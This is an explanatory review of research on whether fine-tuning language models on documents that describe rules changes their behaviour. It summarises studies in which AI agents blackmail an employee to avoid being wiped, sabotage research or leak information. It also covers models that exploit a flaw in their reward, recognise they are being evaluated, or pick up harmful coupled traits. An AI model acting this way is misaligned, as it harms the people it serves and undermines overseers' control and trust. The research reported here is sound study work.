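# Whether training on documents that describe rules changes how language models act

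## Describing a behaviour to a model and demonstrating it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies turn these networks into assistants and, increasingly, into agents that read e-mail, run code and change files for people. Some developers publish a specification, a written account of how their model should behave. Anthropic calls its specification for the Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Models don't automatically follow a specification, so developers train them to, mostly on examples of the behaviour they want. Since 2023 researchers have also tried the less direct method of training on memos, articles, forum threads and stories that describe what the model does and why. Their experiments have had conflicting results about how much such text changes a model's later behaviour.

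A developer can describe a behaviour without giving an example of it, for instance by stating in a product guide that the assistant never deletes files without asking. The developer can also demonstrate that behaviour without mentioning a rule, by writing a transcript in which a user wants space freed on a full disk and the assistant lists four large folders and asks which of them it may remove.

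Descriptions are appealing partly because nobody can write a transcript for every situation an agent will meet, as *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) points out. A trained model therefore has to carry its behaviour beyond the examples. Examples are also ambiguous. A hundred transcripts about full disks fit a rule about deletion and a rule about asking before any slow command equally well. One sentence in a guide settles which rule the developer meant, if it has any effect on the agent.

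### The stages of training, and why the effect is not obvious

In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. For each token (a word or part of a word) the network, with parameters θ, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Training adjusts θ to reduce the next-token loss over a passage x₁, …, x_T:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

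The loss falls when the network gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Midtraining uses the same loss on a narrower selection of text, before developers train the model to act as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with the responses the developer wants, and usually computes the loss only on the response tokens. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempt y at a prompt x instead of imitating a given text. A grader gives the attempt a score r(x, y), and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely.

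By the formula, training on the deletion transcript raises the probability of a question from the assistant after a request like the one to free some disk space. The deployed agent will face requests of that sort. Training on the product guide raises the probability of words such as "never deletes" after earlier text from the guide, which makes the network better at continuing product guides. The loss does not require that improvement to carry over to the case where a user has typed a command and the agent has a tool for deleting files.

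If it does reach that case, researchers call the process out-of-context reasoning. Owain Evans (2023), in *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, contrasts this with reasoning from premises in a prompt. If a prompt contains "A implies B" and "A" and asks whether B is true, a capable model answers correctly. In the out-of-context version, each premise was in a separate training document, and the prompt contains only the question. Evans suggests that the model might retrieve the premises from its weights when it answers, or that training might already have combined them, so that the model needs to retrieve only the conclusion.

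Evans uses the term only for answers given without written intermediate steps. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues use it more widely, for a model that changes its behaviour because of facts it absorbed in training and that the prompt does not refer to. They let their models write in a scratchpad first. The wider sense is the useful one for agents, since many of them reason in writing before they act.

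Pasting the specification into every prompt would be simpler than training on it, and sometimes that works. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, compared prompting with training on documents as ways to get a model to accept a false claim. Prompting did as well or better when the claim was plausible, and much worse when it was outlandish. Another drawback of prompting is that specifications can be long. The 2026 revision of Claude's constitution is about 34,000 tokens, according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026).

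Early results gave some reason for pessimism about training. When Evans's group fine-tuned models on bare statements about invented chatbots, the models failed completely to behave like those chatbots. They succeeded only after the group added about 300 paraphrases of the statements. Later methods fit this finding, since they all expand a few facts into tens of thousands of documents.

### From one rule to a hundred thousand documents

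A synthetic document is machine-written text in the style of ordinary pretraining material. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is further next-token training on many such documents that all agree on the same facts or rules. Wang and colleagues describe an SDF procedure that several later experiments adapt. They studied beliefs about the world (one corpus taught that cakes need frozen butter and a 450-degree oven), but the same procedure can be applied to a rule for an agent, because "this agent asks before deleting" is a factual claim about the agent.

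In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) taught a model about the X100 series, a fictional family of assistants that print a section sign (§) whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Their corpus provides realistic quantities for an example. Suppose a developer wants to use the same quantities to give the file rule to an invented coding agent called Tern.

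The developer starts with a seed description, a full account of a world in which the rule is true. Wang and colleagues call this a universe context. Tern's would describe who builds the agent and what work it does. It would also state that Tern lists the affected files and waits for an answer before deleting any of them, that it treats overwriting as deletion, and that its makers chose this behaviour because people often cannot recover a lost file.

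The description yields a list of key facts. Donnelly and colleagues' list had 11. Tern's list might include "Tern asks before it deletes any file" and "Tern does not take a general instruction to tidy up as permission".

A language model then brainstorms types of document in which each fact could naturally appear. Donnelly and colleagues asked for 75 per fact. For Tern, these could include release notes, a support log, a magazine review or a thread on a system administrators' forum. Eleven facts make 825 combinations of fact and document type.

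Each combination gets 40 document ideas, for 33,000 in all. In one idea for the forum thread, an administrator complains that Tern stopped an overnight clean-up at two in the morning to ask about old log files, and a colleague defends the habit.

Next the language model writes the documents, up to ten for each idea. Donnelly and colleagues finished with 164,470 of them, about five per idea, and roughly 90 million tokens, which works out at some 550 tokens apiece. A passage from the Tern thread could read:

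> It asked because "clean up the server" isn't the same as "delete these 212 files". Tern does that every time, and it's in the admin guide. If you answer the question before you go home, the job will run.

Wang and colleagues add a revision step, in which a model criticises and rewrites each draft to remove leftover placeholders and contradictions of the seed description. They first reported that revision helped a great deal, but corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not received the seed description, and with the bug fixed, revision brings a smaller gain. Consistency seems to matter most. On their strictest test of belief, a million tokens of paraphrased seed description did about as well as a million tokens of finished documents.

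The last step is training, with the next-token loss given above. Wang and colleagues usually made one pass over 40,000 documents, and found that more documents strengthened belief in every model they tried. Other recipes vary a good deal. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents and 200 million tokens, mixed in equal parts with ordinary web text, and began each document with a short tag that was excluded from the loss. The tag and the web text are both meant to keep a model from bringing up the new subject in unrelated conversations. That precaution could be a handicap for an agent rule, since Tern has to act on the rule when nobody has mentioned it.

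A whole specification needs some preparation before it can enter the pipeline. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) wrote five-rule constitutions and had Claude Opus 4.6 break each one into domains, then subdomains, then single assertions about the model's character, each labelled by kind (behaviour, value, preference and so on). They told Claude not to add assertions that the specification does not contain. The file rule would yield a behaviour, "When a task would delete files, Tern lists them and waits", and perhaps a value, "Tern regards the user as the best judge of which files matter". They trained on 25 million tokens of the resulting documents per constitution, then used 5,104 question–answer pairs for SFT and ran 60 steps of RL.

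SDF, the method of training on these documents, can be applied before or after a model learns to follow instructions. Khursheed and colleagues applied it to a finished assistant, gpt-oss-20b. Baines and colleagues used it as midtraining. They trained base models, which have had only pretraining, on the documents and then taught them to follow instructions.

Documents that describe a behaviour can also demonstrate it, which complicates the interpretation of nearly every result in this field. The forum thread about Tern describes a habit, but it also recounts an occasion when Tern asked, which is partway to a demonstration. Khursheed and colleagues prompted for documents that discuss, mention or demonstrate the trait, without distinguishing between them. Hu and colleagues excluded demonstrations from their documents. Baines and colleagues found many explicit demonstrations in their corpus and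 built a second version that replaced some of them with plain description. So a finding that documents changed a model's behaviour can mean different things, depending on how much the documents demonstrated that behaviour.

### Two routes from text to action

Suppose the training works and Tern begins to ask. Researchers have proposed two accounts of how the documents could have brought that about.

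On the self-knowledge account, the model learns facts about a particular assistant and applies them to itself. Knowing what Tern does only helps a model that also takes itself to be Tern. Donnelly and colleagues hoped that training would directly lead the model to adopt the X100 rule, and otherwise they told it in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that it was an X100. After the document stage, their model could already print the sign when it took a prompt for a test. It reasoned at length about whether this was an evaluation and whether it ought to print the sign, so its written reasoning showed how the rule in the documents led to the action. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ambitious version of the account, in which documents supply a clear and detailed picture of a character and later fine-tuning on a few of its traits may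 bring out all the rest.

The expectation account does not require a model to recognise itself in the documents. Pretraining text is full of AIs, many from science fiction and many dangerous, and a network trained to continue such text learns to expect certain behaviour from AIs. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on these expectations in situations its safety training has not covered. Documents about well-behaved AIs would then help by changing the expectations, whatever the AIs in them are called. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a simulated sabotage scenario when the AI in it had another name than when it was Claude. It also reports that fictional stories about decent AIs reduced misbehaviour in test scenarios unrelated to the stories. Both observations support the expectation account. So does *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose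 findings suggest that the amount of discussion of AI already present in ordinary text affects how aligned a model becomes.

The accounts make different predictions about names. If documents about Tern change a model that goes by another name and has never been told it is Tern, self-knowledge cannot explain the change. The Sonnet 4 result is hard to explain with only one of the accounts. The name Claude lowered the rate of misbehaviour, so the model had associated something with that name, but the rate was still quite high when the name was used. Both processes could easily operate together, and a typical corpus encourages both because it describes a named assistant behaving well for stated reasons.

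### What counts as transfer

A model that can recite the file rule may still delete files, so a test of whether training on the rule worked should measure what the model does. A model can also use a claim that it rejects when asked to judge it. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model then used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but picked the true inverse square law when it saw both accounts and had to judge between them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) later concluded that SDF often, though not always, implants genuine belief.

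Transfer, then, is a change in actions, relative to a control model, in situations the documents do not show. If a is the action the rule calls for and s is such a situation, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = P_{\text{documents}}(a \mid s) - P_{\text{control}}(a \mid s)$$

averaged over many situations. For Tern, s could be a database migration that drops an old table, if no document ever touches on databases. A stricter form uses a held-out rule, one that appears in the documents and that the later fine-tuning never demonstrates. The developer might fine-tune Tern on transcripts of every rule except the one about files, and then test that one.

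A control model gets the same training except for the documents under test, but experimenters differ on how closely the rest of the training should match. In one comparison, Kutasov and colleagues let the control skip the document stage, which leaves open whether extra training of any kind would have helped. Baines and colleagues address this by training their control on an equal number of tokens of unrelated text. Hu and colleagues trained models on two opposed corpora, one in which Claude exploits flaws in its grading and one in which it never does. The relevant keywords appear with similar frequency in both, so a difference between the two models must come from what the documents assert about Claude. *Constitutional adapters* has the most careful control. It used one pipeline to generate both the constitutional documents and a matching set based on an invented handbook of careful work,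 which copies the constitution's structure and tone but contains no ethics and no mention of AI. The handbook documents contain just as much earnest prescription, so if a model trained on them improves as well, the constitution's content was not responsible.

### The agentic misalignment test

Many of the experiments measure transfer with the agentic misalignment scenarios that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. In each one, a model works as an agent in a simulated office, with tools and a goal, and a harmful act would help it achieve the goal or avoid being replaced.

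In the best-known scenario, the agent handles a company's e-mail, and its instructions give it a purpose such as serving American interests. It reads messages showing that new leadership has approved wiping the system and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail. The agent can write to Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, raise an objection with management, or keep working and let the wipe proceed. The score is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful action. Related scenarios give the agent a chance to leak information. Kutasov and colleagues average the blackmail case with two others, in which the agent can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

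The test is useful for studying training on documents because a specification need not mention similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude's constitution does not directly address them, so any improvement after training on text about the constitution must come from generalisation. The test loses this advantage once a developer trains a model on similar scenarios. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training.

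Scores do not compare well across models, either. In the experiments of *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), versions of Llama 3.3 70B blackmailed in fewer than 3% of runs whatever their training data, so training on documents could reduce the rate by almost nothing. Leaking, however, rose to 15.5% after fine-tuning on tool-use transcripts that were benign from the start. Even harmless training can therefore shift the result on this test, and a comparison with an untrained model can mislead. Some models also recognise that they are being tested. Donnelly and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B, before they had trained it, wrote in 13.5% of its runs on these scenarios that someone was evaluating it. Finally, the scenarios concern an agent that turns on a company with legitimate interests. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which a company wants its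 agent to help hide a crime.

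## Chatbots that were described but never shown

The earliest experiments on this question grew out of a worry about safety tests. New language models train on web papers and code that explain how developers test such models, so a model might recall how a test works and behave well only during the test. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) set out to measure the ability this would require, which is to act on a description learned in training without having seen an example. A developer who trains an agent on a written rule relies on the same ability.

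### Seven invented chatbots

Berglund and colleagues made up seven chatbots, each with a name and a single habit, and trained a model on text that described these habits. One chatbot, Pangolin, answers every question in German. The test prompt stated that Pangolin had received a question, such as what the weather was like, and stopped where Pangolin's answer should begin. The model passed if it continued in German. The prompt did not mention German, and no training document contained an answer from Pangolin.

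In the first version of the experiment, the training text for each chatbot was one sentence repeated 300 times. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, trained on these sentences for up to five passes and then answered 100 questions per chatbot. It got at most 6% right. Without this training, it got 2%, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in their automatic grading.

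The researchers then had ChatGPT write 300 versions of each description ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin" is one) and checked by hand that none contained an example of the habit. GPT-3 now scored 17%. They tried paraphrases because real facts appear in pretraining text in many wordings, but they did not find out why paraphrasing helps.

The researchers also added three chatbots that the training text both described and demonstrated, with 50 examples each. They hoped GPT-3 would learn from these three that descriptions predict how a chatbot behaves, and apply this to the seven it had only seen described. Adding the demonstrated chatbots had no effect when the training text simply repeated the descriptions, but when it paraphrased them, the average score for the seven rose further, to 37%. Later tests of held-out rules have the same structure.

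The scores behind that average were very uneven:

| Chatbot | Described habit | Largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | Smallest GPT-3 (0.4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" to everything | 100% | 60% |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | 70% | 0% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's international calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in the input | 10% | 0% |
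| Narwhal | Labels the sentiment of the input | 10% | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Quokka is weak evidence, because the descriptions contained the sentence that Quokka repeats, and a model could pass by associating the name with the sentence. Raccoon and Aardvark are much better evidence, because no description contained the antonyms or the calling codes, so GPT-3 had to work out what the habit required for each new input. With this prompt, GPT-3 failed completely on Pangolin, the example Berglund and colleagues use to explain their experiment, although other wordings did produce German.

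Accuracy rose with size across the four GPT-3 models, from 10% to 14%, 29% and 37%. Nearly all of the smallest model's 10% came from Quokka. With this prompt, Meta's LLaMA-1 models gained much less from size, averaging about 22% on the seven tasks at 7 billion parameters and 23% at 13 billion. GPT-3 also improved with size on a second set of tasks, which an automatic procedure chose from a public collection. Larger models also did better when the prompt itself contained the instruction, so part of the improvement does not come from remembering descriptions. The larger models still did better with the instruction in the prompt than with a description learned in training.

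Recalling a description was easier than acting on it. Given enough paraphrases of the descriptions, even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does, but extra data improved their behaviour much less. Mixing in ordinary web text until it made up 80% of the training data lowered accuracy only modestly.

### Two facts learned separately

In a harder version of the test, the prompt referred to the chatbot only as the assistant of a fictitious company called Latent. Some training documents stated that Latent had released Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answers in German, but none mentioned both Latent and German. To pass, a model had to combine the two facts and reply in German.

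The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had the best average, at 9%. Scores were close to zero on every task except the German one, where GPT-3 models answered most questions correctly with one wording of the prompt. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the German replies, because the prompt shared no keywords with the documents about German. They may be right, but the result is fragile because it comes from one task and one wording.

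Some of the same researchers later tested newer models. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained GPT-4o and three smaller models on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 cases, the training data also included the answer to a question combining the two facts. On 243 new cases, the models recalled each fact perfectly. They also did well on questions like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" if they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

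The failure depended on how the models learned the facts. After training on the statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language, because it already knew who created Python. Models also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document.

Someone writing documents about an agent can avoid this problem fairly easily. If customers will know Tern as "the assistant in the billing app", some documents should include both that phrase and the file rule. Agents that reason in writing before they act also have an advantage over the models in these tests, which had to reply at once.

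### Descriptions that contradict the demonstrations

In the chatbot experiments, nothing in the training data contradicted the descriptions. When a developer trains a model on a specification, the examples in the training data may contradict it. Meinke and Evans (2023) deliberately created such conflicts in *Tell, don't show*.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model on short exchanges about problems with twelve body parts and twelve objects. The assistant refused to help with body parts, such as an infected ear, and began with "Sorry". It gave advice about objects, such as a broken chair, and began with "Sure". For another four body parts and four objects, the training text contained only descriptions of how chatbots should respond, in hundreds of phrasings. Half of these descriptions followed the pattern in the exchanges. The other half reversed it, so that chatbots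 were supposed to answer questions about two of the body parts and refuse questions about two of the objects. The descriptions were about chatbots in general, so the model also had to apply them to itself.

A model trained only on the exchanges learned the pattern well. For body parts it had not seen, its median probability of beginning with "Sure" was 1%, against 89% for objects. To measure what the descriptions added, Meinke and Evans compared this model with one trained on both kinds of text. For a topic x,

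$$\text{effect}(x) = s_x\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{both}}(\text{Sure}\mid x)}{p_{\text{both}}(\text{Sorry}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{exchanges}}(\text{Sure}\mid x)}{p_{\text{exchanges}}(\text{Sorry}\mid x)}\right)$$

where s is +1 if the descriptions call for advice on x and −1 if they call for refusal. A positive effect means that the descriptions moved the model in the direction they called for. The unit is the nat, and an effect of one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

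Over 20 training runs, the average effect was 0.58 nats (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94), so the descriptions had a real but very small influence. A shift of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 1% chance of giving advice about knees to about 1.8%. Meinke and Evans give 3%, which is too high for a shift of that size. There were hundreds of descriptions and only 24 demonstrations, but the demonstrations still determined almost everything the model did.

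Meinke and Evans used a different task to test the influence of model size. They trained models on 300 short profiles of teachers, in which 80% of European teachers were men and 80% of African teachers were women, or the reverse. Descriptions then stated that nearly all teachers in a country missing from the profiles were women, or that nearly all were men. In the GPT-3 family, the effect was 0.31 nats for the smallest model and 0.52 for the largest, which has more than 400 times as many parameters, but only 0.18 for one of the models in between. The two Llama-2 models showed larger effects, 1.46 nats for the smaller model and 0.99 for the larger.

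If the profiles alone would lead a model to make 20% of a country's teachers women, 0.52 nats raises the share to about 30% and 1.46 nats to about 52%. A model that fully accepted the descriptions would be at around 90%. Model size clearly mattered less here than it had for Pangolin and the others, and results differed more between model families than between small and large models.

A sceptic could say that the models had merely learned to produce the word "Female" after the name of a country that had appeared near it. Meinke and Evans went to some trouble to rule this out:

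- They prompted the models with a country's capital, which the descriptions did not mention. The effect in the largest GPT-3 fell to 0.31 nats.
- They wrote new descriptions that named only cities and prompted with the country, which gave 0.22 nats.
- They replaced "male" and "female" in the descriptions with words such as "men" and "women", so that the word the model had to produce never appeared beside the country. This gave 0.35 nats.

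The effects shrank each time, so some of the original effect may well have come from matching words. The remaining effect is hard to explain unless the model learned what the descriptions meant.

Experiments with weather reports gave similar results, with one exception. GPT-3 was trained on reports in which rain grew more or less common from January to October, and on statements that November or December was almost always sunny or almost always rainy. The statements shifted its forecasts by 0.34 nats, roughly the difference between a 20% and a 26% chance of rain. When the reports instead alternated between sunny and rainy years, statements about particular years had no measurable effect (−0.01 nats, from four runs). Meinke and Evans do not explain the exception. GPT-3 had learned the alternation well enough to continue it into years outside its training data, so the demonstrated pattern may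 have been too strong for the statements to override.

In another experiment by Berglund and colleagues, two invented news outlets gave conflicting accounts of 60 chatbots, and demonstrations of 40 of them showed which outlet had been right. When asked about the other 20, GPT-3 usually repeated the more reliable outlet's account. It did so 92% of the time when that outlet had been right in three cases out of four. This experiment tested only how GPT-3 described the chatbots, and early attempts to test whether it would also act on the more reliable outlet's accounts were inconclusive.

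### Recognising a chatbot from its replies

In all of these tests, the model was given a name or a topic and had to produce the behaviour. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested the reverse in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots: Pangolin, a version of Albatross that gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The training text again contained no examples of the behaviour. The researchers then gave each model a conversation in which the assistant had already behaved like one of the three chatbots, and asked the model for its name and a description of how it behaves.

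After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. The next most common name, Axolotl, came up in fewer than 1% of cases. However, GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when the conversation contained no examples, which makes the result less impressive. It failed to recognise the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowel words made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini recognised none of the three. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, but a model can infer the behaviour from the conversation without using the descriptions.

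### What descriptions do to later training

After training a model on documents that describe a behaviour, developers usually train the behaviour directly as well. Two of these experiments suggest that the documents can make this later training more effective.

Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o on Axolotl's behaviour in seven rounds of 50 examples. In the first round, 30% to 40% of the words in the answers began with vowels, and in the last round more than 90% did. A copy of GPT-4o that had earlier trained on the descriptions was using words that began with vowels half the time after four rounds. A copy without the descriptions took all seven rounds to reach that level. GPT-4o mini showed no such difference.

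The evidence is mixed on whether GPT-4o learned faster because it inferred that it was being trained to be Axolotl. The model called itself Axolotl more often during the first two rounds, then less and less often except for a jump in the fifth round, while its use of vowel words rose most sharply from the fourth round on. Imran and colleagues suggest that later training may have erased some of what the model had learned earlier. Another problem is that the control had no extra training of any kind before the seven rounds. Training on the descriptions had made GPT-4o's answers shorter and more uniform in length, and the researchers do not know how that affected the results.

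Berglund and colleagues had a better control in an earlier experiment with reinforcement learning. They trained one version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the full set of chatbot descriptions and another on the same set without Pangolin's. Both versions then practised writing one-sentence film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{german}(y)$$

The sentiment score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more positive reviews. The second term adds ten points if the review is in German. The prompts were in English and contained no hint of the bonus.

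The version without Pangolin's descriptions never discovered the higher reward for writing in German. Its reviews became more positive, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. After 500 training steps, the other version was writing 88% of its reviews in German and averaged a reward of 9.16. All figures are averages over 50 runs. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, and the descriptions had made German just likely enough for this to happen. With similar training data and a different prompt, the same LLaMA model had answered in German as Pangolin only 9% of the time. Descriptions can therefore determine what a model learns later, even if they have little visible effect on its behaviour beforehand.

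That could be useful to a developer whose reward matches the specification. Berglund and colleagues present it as a danger, because the model had used something it read to exploit a flaw in its reward. Once the model had learned to answer in German as Pangolin, it also went beyond the description and began to do so under other chatbots' names, though far less often.

### Habits with nothing at stake

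These experiments established that a model can act on a description of behaviour it has never seen demonstrated, and that keyword matching does not fully explain this. But the behaviours were all quirks that show in a single reply, and they relied on skills the models already had. Deciding whether Tern may overwrite an old configuration file during an urgent repair takes more judgement than checking whether Pangolin has answered in German, which a language detector can do, and Tern might face that decision forty steps into a task. Berglund and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-3 could answer in German before they trained it, so the descriptions only had to bring out an existing ability.

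Complying also required no trade-off from the models, which had no tools, no goal of their own in the prompt and nobody to harm. Pangolin gives nothing up by answering in German, whereas Tern's rule leaves a job unfinished whenever the user is asleep. The closest thing to a competing pressure was the contrary examples that Meinke and Evans used, and the descriptions had little effect against those. The film-review experiment rewarded exactly the behaviour that the descriptions specified, so it could not show whether a model would still follow a described rule when breaking it is rewarded.

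GPT-3 also had an easier task than an agent at work, which has to apply the rule to itself. The prompts about Pangolin only required GPT-3 to continue a text about a chatbot with that name, which it could do as a novelist writes dialogue for a character.

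## How a stated fact comes to affect behaviour, and when it does not

When answering as Raccoon, GPT-3 gave antonyms after training on text that only described Raccoon doing so. The next-token loss does not require this, because many settings of a network's weights fit the same training text equally well, and most of them would leave Raccoon's behaviour unchanged. An explanation therefore has to show why gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, tends to reach settings that apply a description to new cases.

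### Why training links two facts

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for a simple kind of inference. For example, the training text might state that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and elsewhere that Raul lives in Paris. A model that concludes that Raul speaks French has inferred something its training text does not state.

The researchers fine-tuned five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. The text gave everyone's city but the language of only a fifth of them. For the other people, the researchers ranked ten candidate languages by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. The right language had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13, so it nearly always came first.

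To find out why, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single attention layer, which selects earlier tokens and uses two matrices, W_V and W_O, to turn them into scores for the next token. Theorists often merge the two into one matrix, W = W_O W_V^⊤, because the network can still represent the same functions. However, merging them changes what the network learns. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices gave the right answers for people whose second fact was missing.

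The difference comes from a preference for small weights. When a network can fit its data perfectly, gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that still give each right answer a fixed lead over the wrong ones. For a merged matrix, "smallest" refers to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Any entry that the data do not constrain then goes to zero, and the network infers nothing. With separate matrices, training keeps both factors small, which amounts to minimising the nuclear norm of W:

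$$\|W\|_* = \min_{W_O W_V^\top = W} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|W_O\|_F^2 + \|W_V\|_F^2\right)$$

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is low when the rows repeat a few patterns. Filling a gap by copying an existing pattern can therefore give a lower norm than leaving the gap at zero.

A small example with a rule shows the effect. Say a company called Northgate makes two agents, Wren and Tern. The documents state that Northgate makes both and that Wren asks before deleting files, but they leave out what Tern does. Ignoring the competing answers, the network's scores are:

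| | Wren | Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate makes it | 1 | 1 |
| It asks before deleting | 1 | x |

Training fixes the three ones and leaves x free. The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0, where the network makes no prediction about Tern. The nuclear norm is √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which is about 2.24 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where the network associates the rule with Tern as strongly as with Wren.

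If there are four agents like Tern for every Wren, the minimum moves to x = ½. This agrees with the general result that Huang and colleagues prove, in which the right answer leads every wrong one by at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\ 1\right\}$$

Here m_train is the number of subjects for which the text gives both facts, and m_test is the number for which it gives only one. Only the ratio of the two matters, and even one fully described subject produces some inference. This fits the experiments with real models, where four fully described people per city were enough. But the proof covers only one layer with a fixed pattern of attention, so it is only a plausible account for large models.

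### False inferences from the same process

The arithmetic would be the same if the second row of the table read "It has a green icon". Gradient descent links facts that occur together, whether or not one is a reason for the other. Huang and colleagues tested this with arbitrary pairings, such as everyone who lives in Paris writing code in Java. The models often extended these pairings to new people too.

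The evidence for false inferences is weaker than the evidence for true ones. If a model had learned only that the answer was one of five programming languages, guessing among them would give an average rank of 2. Of the 20 averages for arbitrary pairings, half were below 1, but three were above 2. The models did best when the pairing agreed with what they had already learned.

When documents describe a character with two behaviours, training a model to show one can also bring out the other. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on documents about fictitious characters who each had two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Another, Quanquer, is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. The documents alone had almost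 no effect on the models' behaviour. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that demonstrated only the harmless behaviour, and the other behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of test answers. It did not appear in models given the same fine-tuning without the documents.

These links also formed chains. When Hahm and colleagues added documents about a different character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky, training Qwen on the rubber-duck style led it to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned ducks and whisky together. Linked behaviours also appeared without fine-tuning. After training on the original documents, a system prompt that asked only for the harmless behaviour produced the other one in about half of the answers.

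The researchers argue that the links are specific, since training Qwen to like chemistry instead of quantum mechanics brought out Quanquer's ambitions in only 10% of answers. In at least one case, the documents could explain the specificity. The instructions for writing about Acaciawl, a character that loves owls and acacia trees, included the claim that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. A model trained on text containing that claim might simply have been following it.

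A developer who documents an agent's whole character and then demonstrates a few of its traits relies on this process to bring out the rest. The same process would bring out an unwanted trait just as readily. If the documents about Tern happen to show it often being curt with beginners, later training on the file rule could make Tern curt.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Models miss many inferences that look easier than these. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" typically cannot answer "Who is A's son?", though it can easily do so if the statement is in its prompt. Berglund and others named this failure the reversal curse.

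Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning a model on a set of documents with putting the documents in its prompt, using the same multiple-choice test for both. They worked mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash. One set of documents described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". After fine-tuning on text that always put the name first, the model scored close to zero when it had to pick the name that fitted a description. With all the text in its prompt, it was almost always right.

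The model showed a similar gap on simple deductions. The researchers fine-tuned it on pairs of statements like "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." and tested whether it would conclude that all troff are yomp. It did better than chance but much worse than when the statements were in the prompt. Preliminary tests with an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, a task closer to following a rule, had broadly the same result.

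Fine-tuning worked better when a fact was part of a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real words with nonsense, and described it in 2,200 short articles. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusion. The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles gave only the parent category, leaving the model to infer the rest. Even putting the articles in the prompt helped very little with these. A model trained only on the statement that Northgate makes Tern is in much the same position.

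One likely reason the training worked for Raul but failed in these cases is that the models had already learned to answer "French" for other people in Paris. In the celebrity test, the right name had never come after a description, and the fine-tuned model always chose a name that had come after one. If this explanation is right, a rule like Tern's is a fairly easy case, because assistants already know how to ask for permission and only have to learn when to do it.

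Adding inferences to the training data made up much of the shortfall. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole dataset in a prompt and asked it to infer what followed from each document in combination with the others. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset scored almost as well on the celebrity test as putting everything in the prompt, and better on several other tests.

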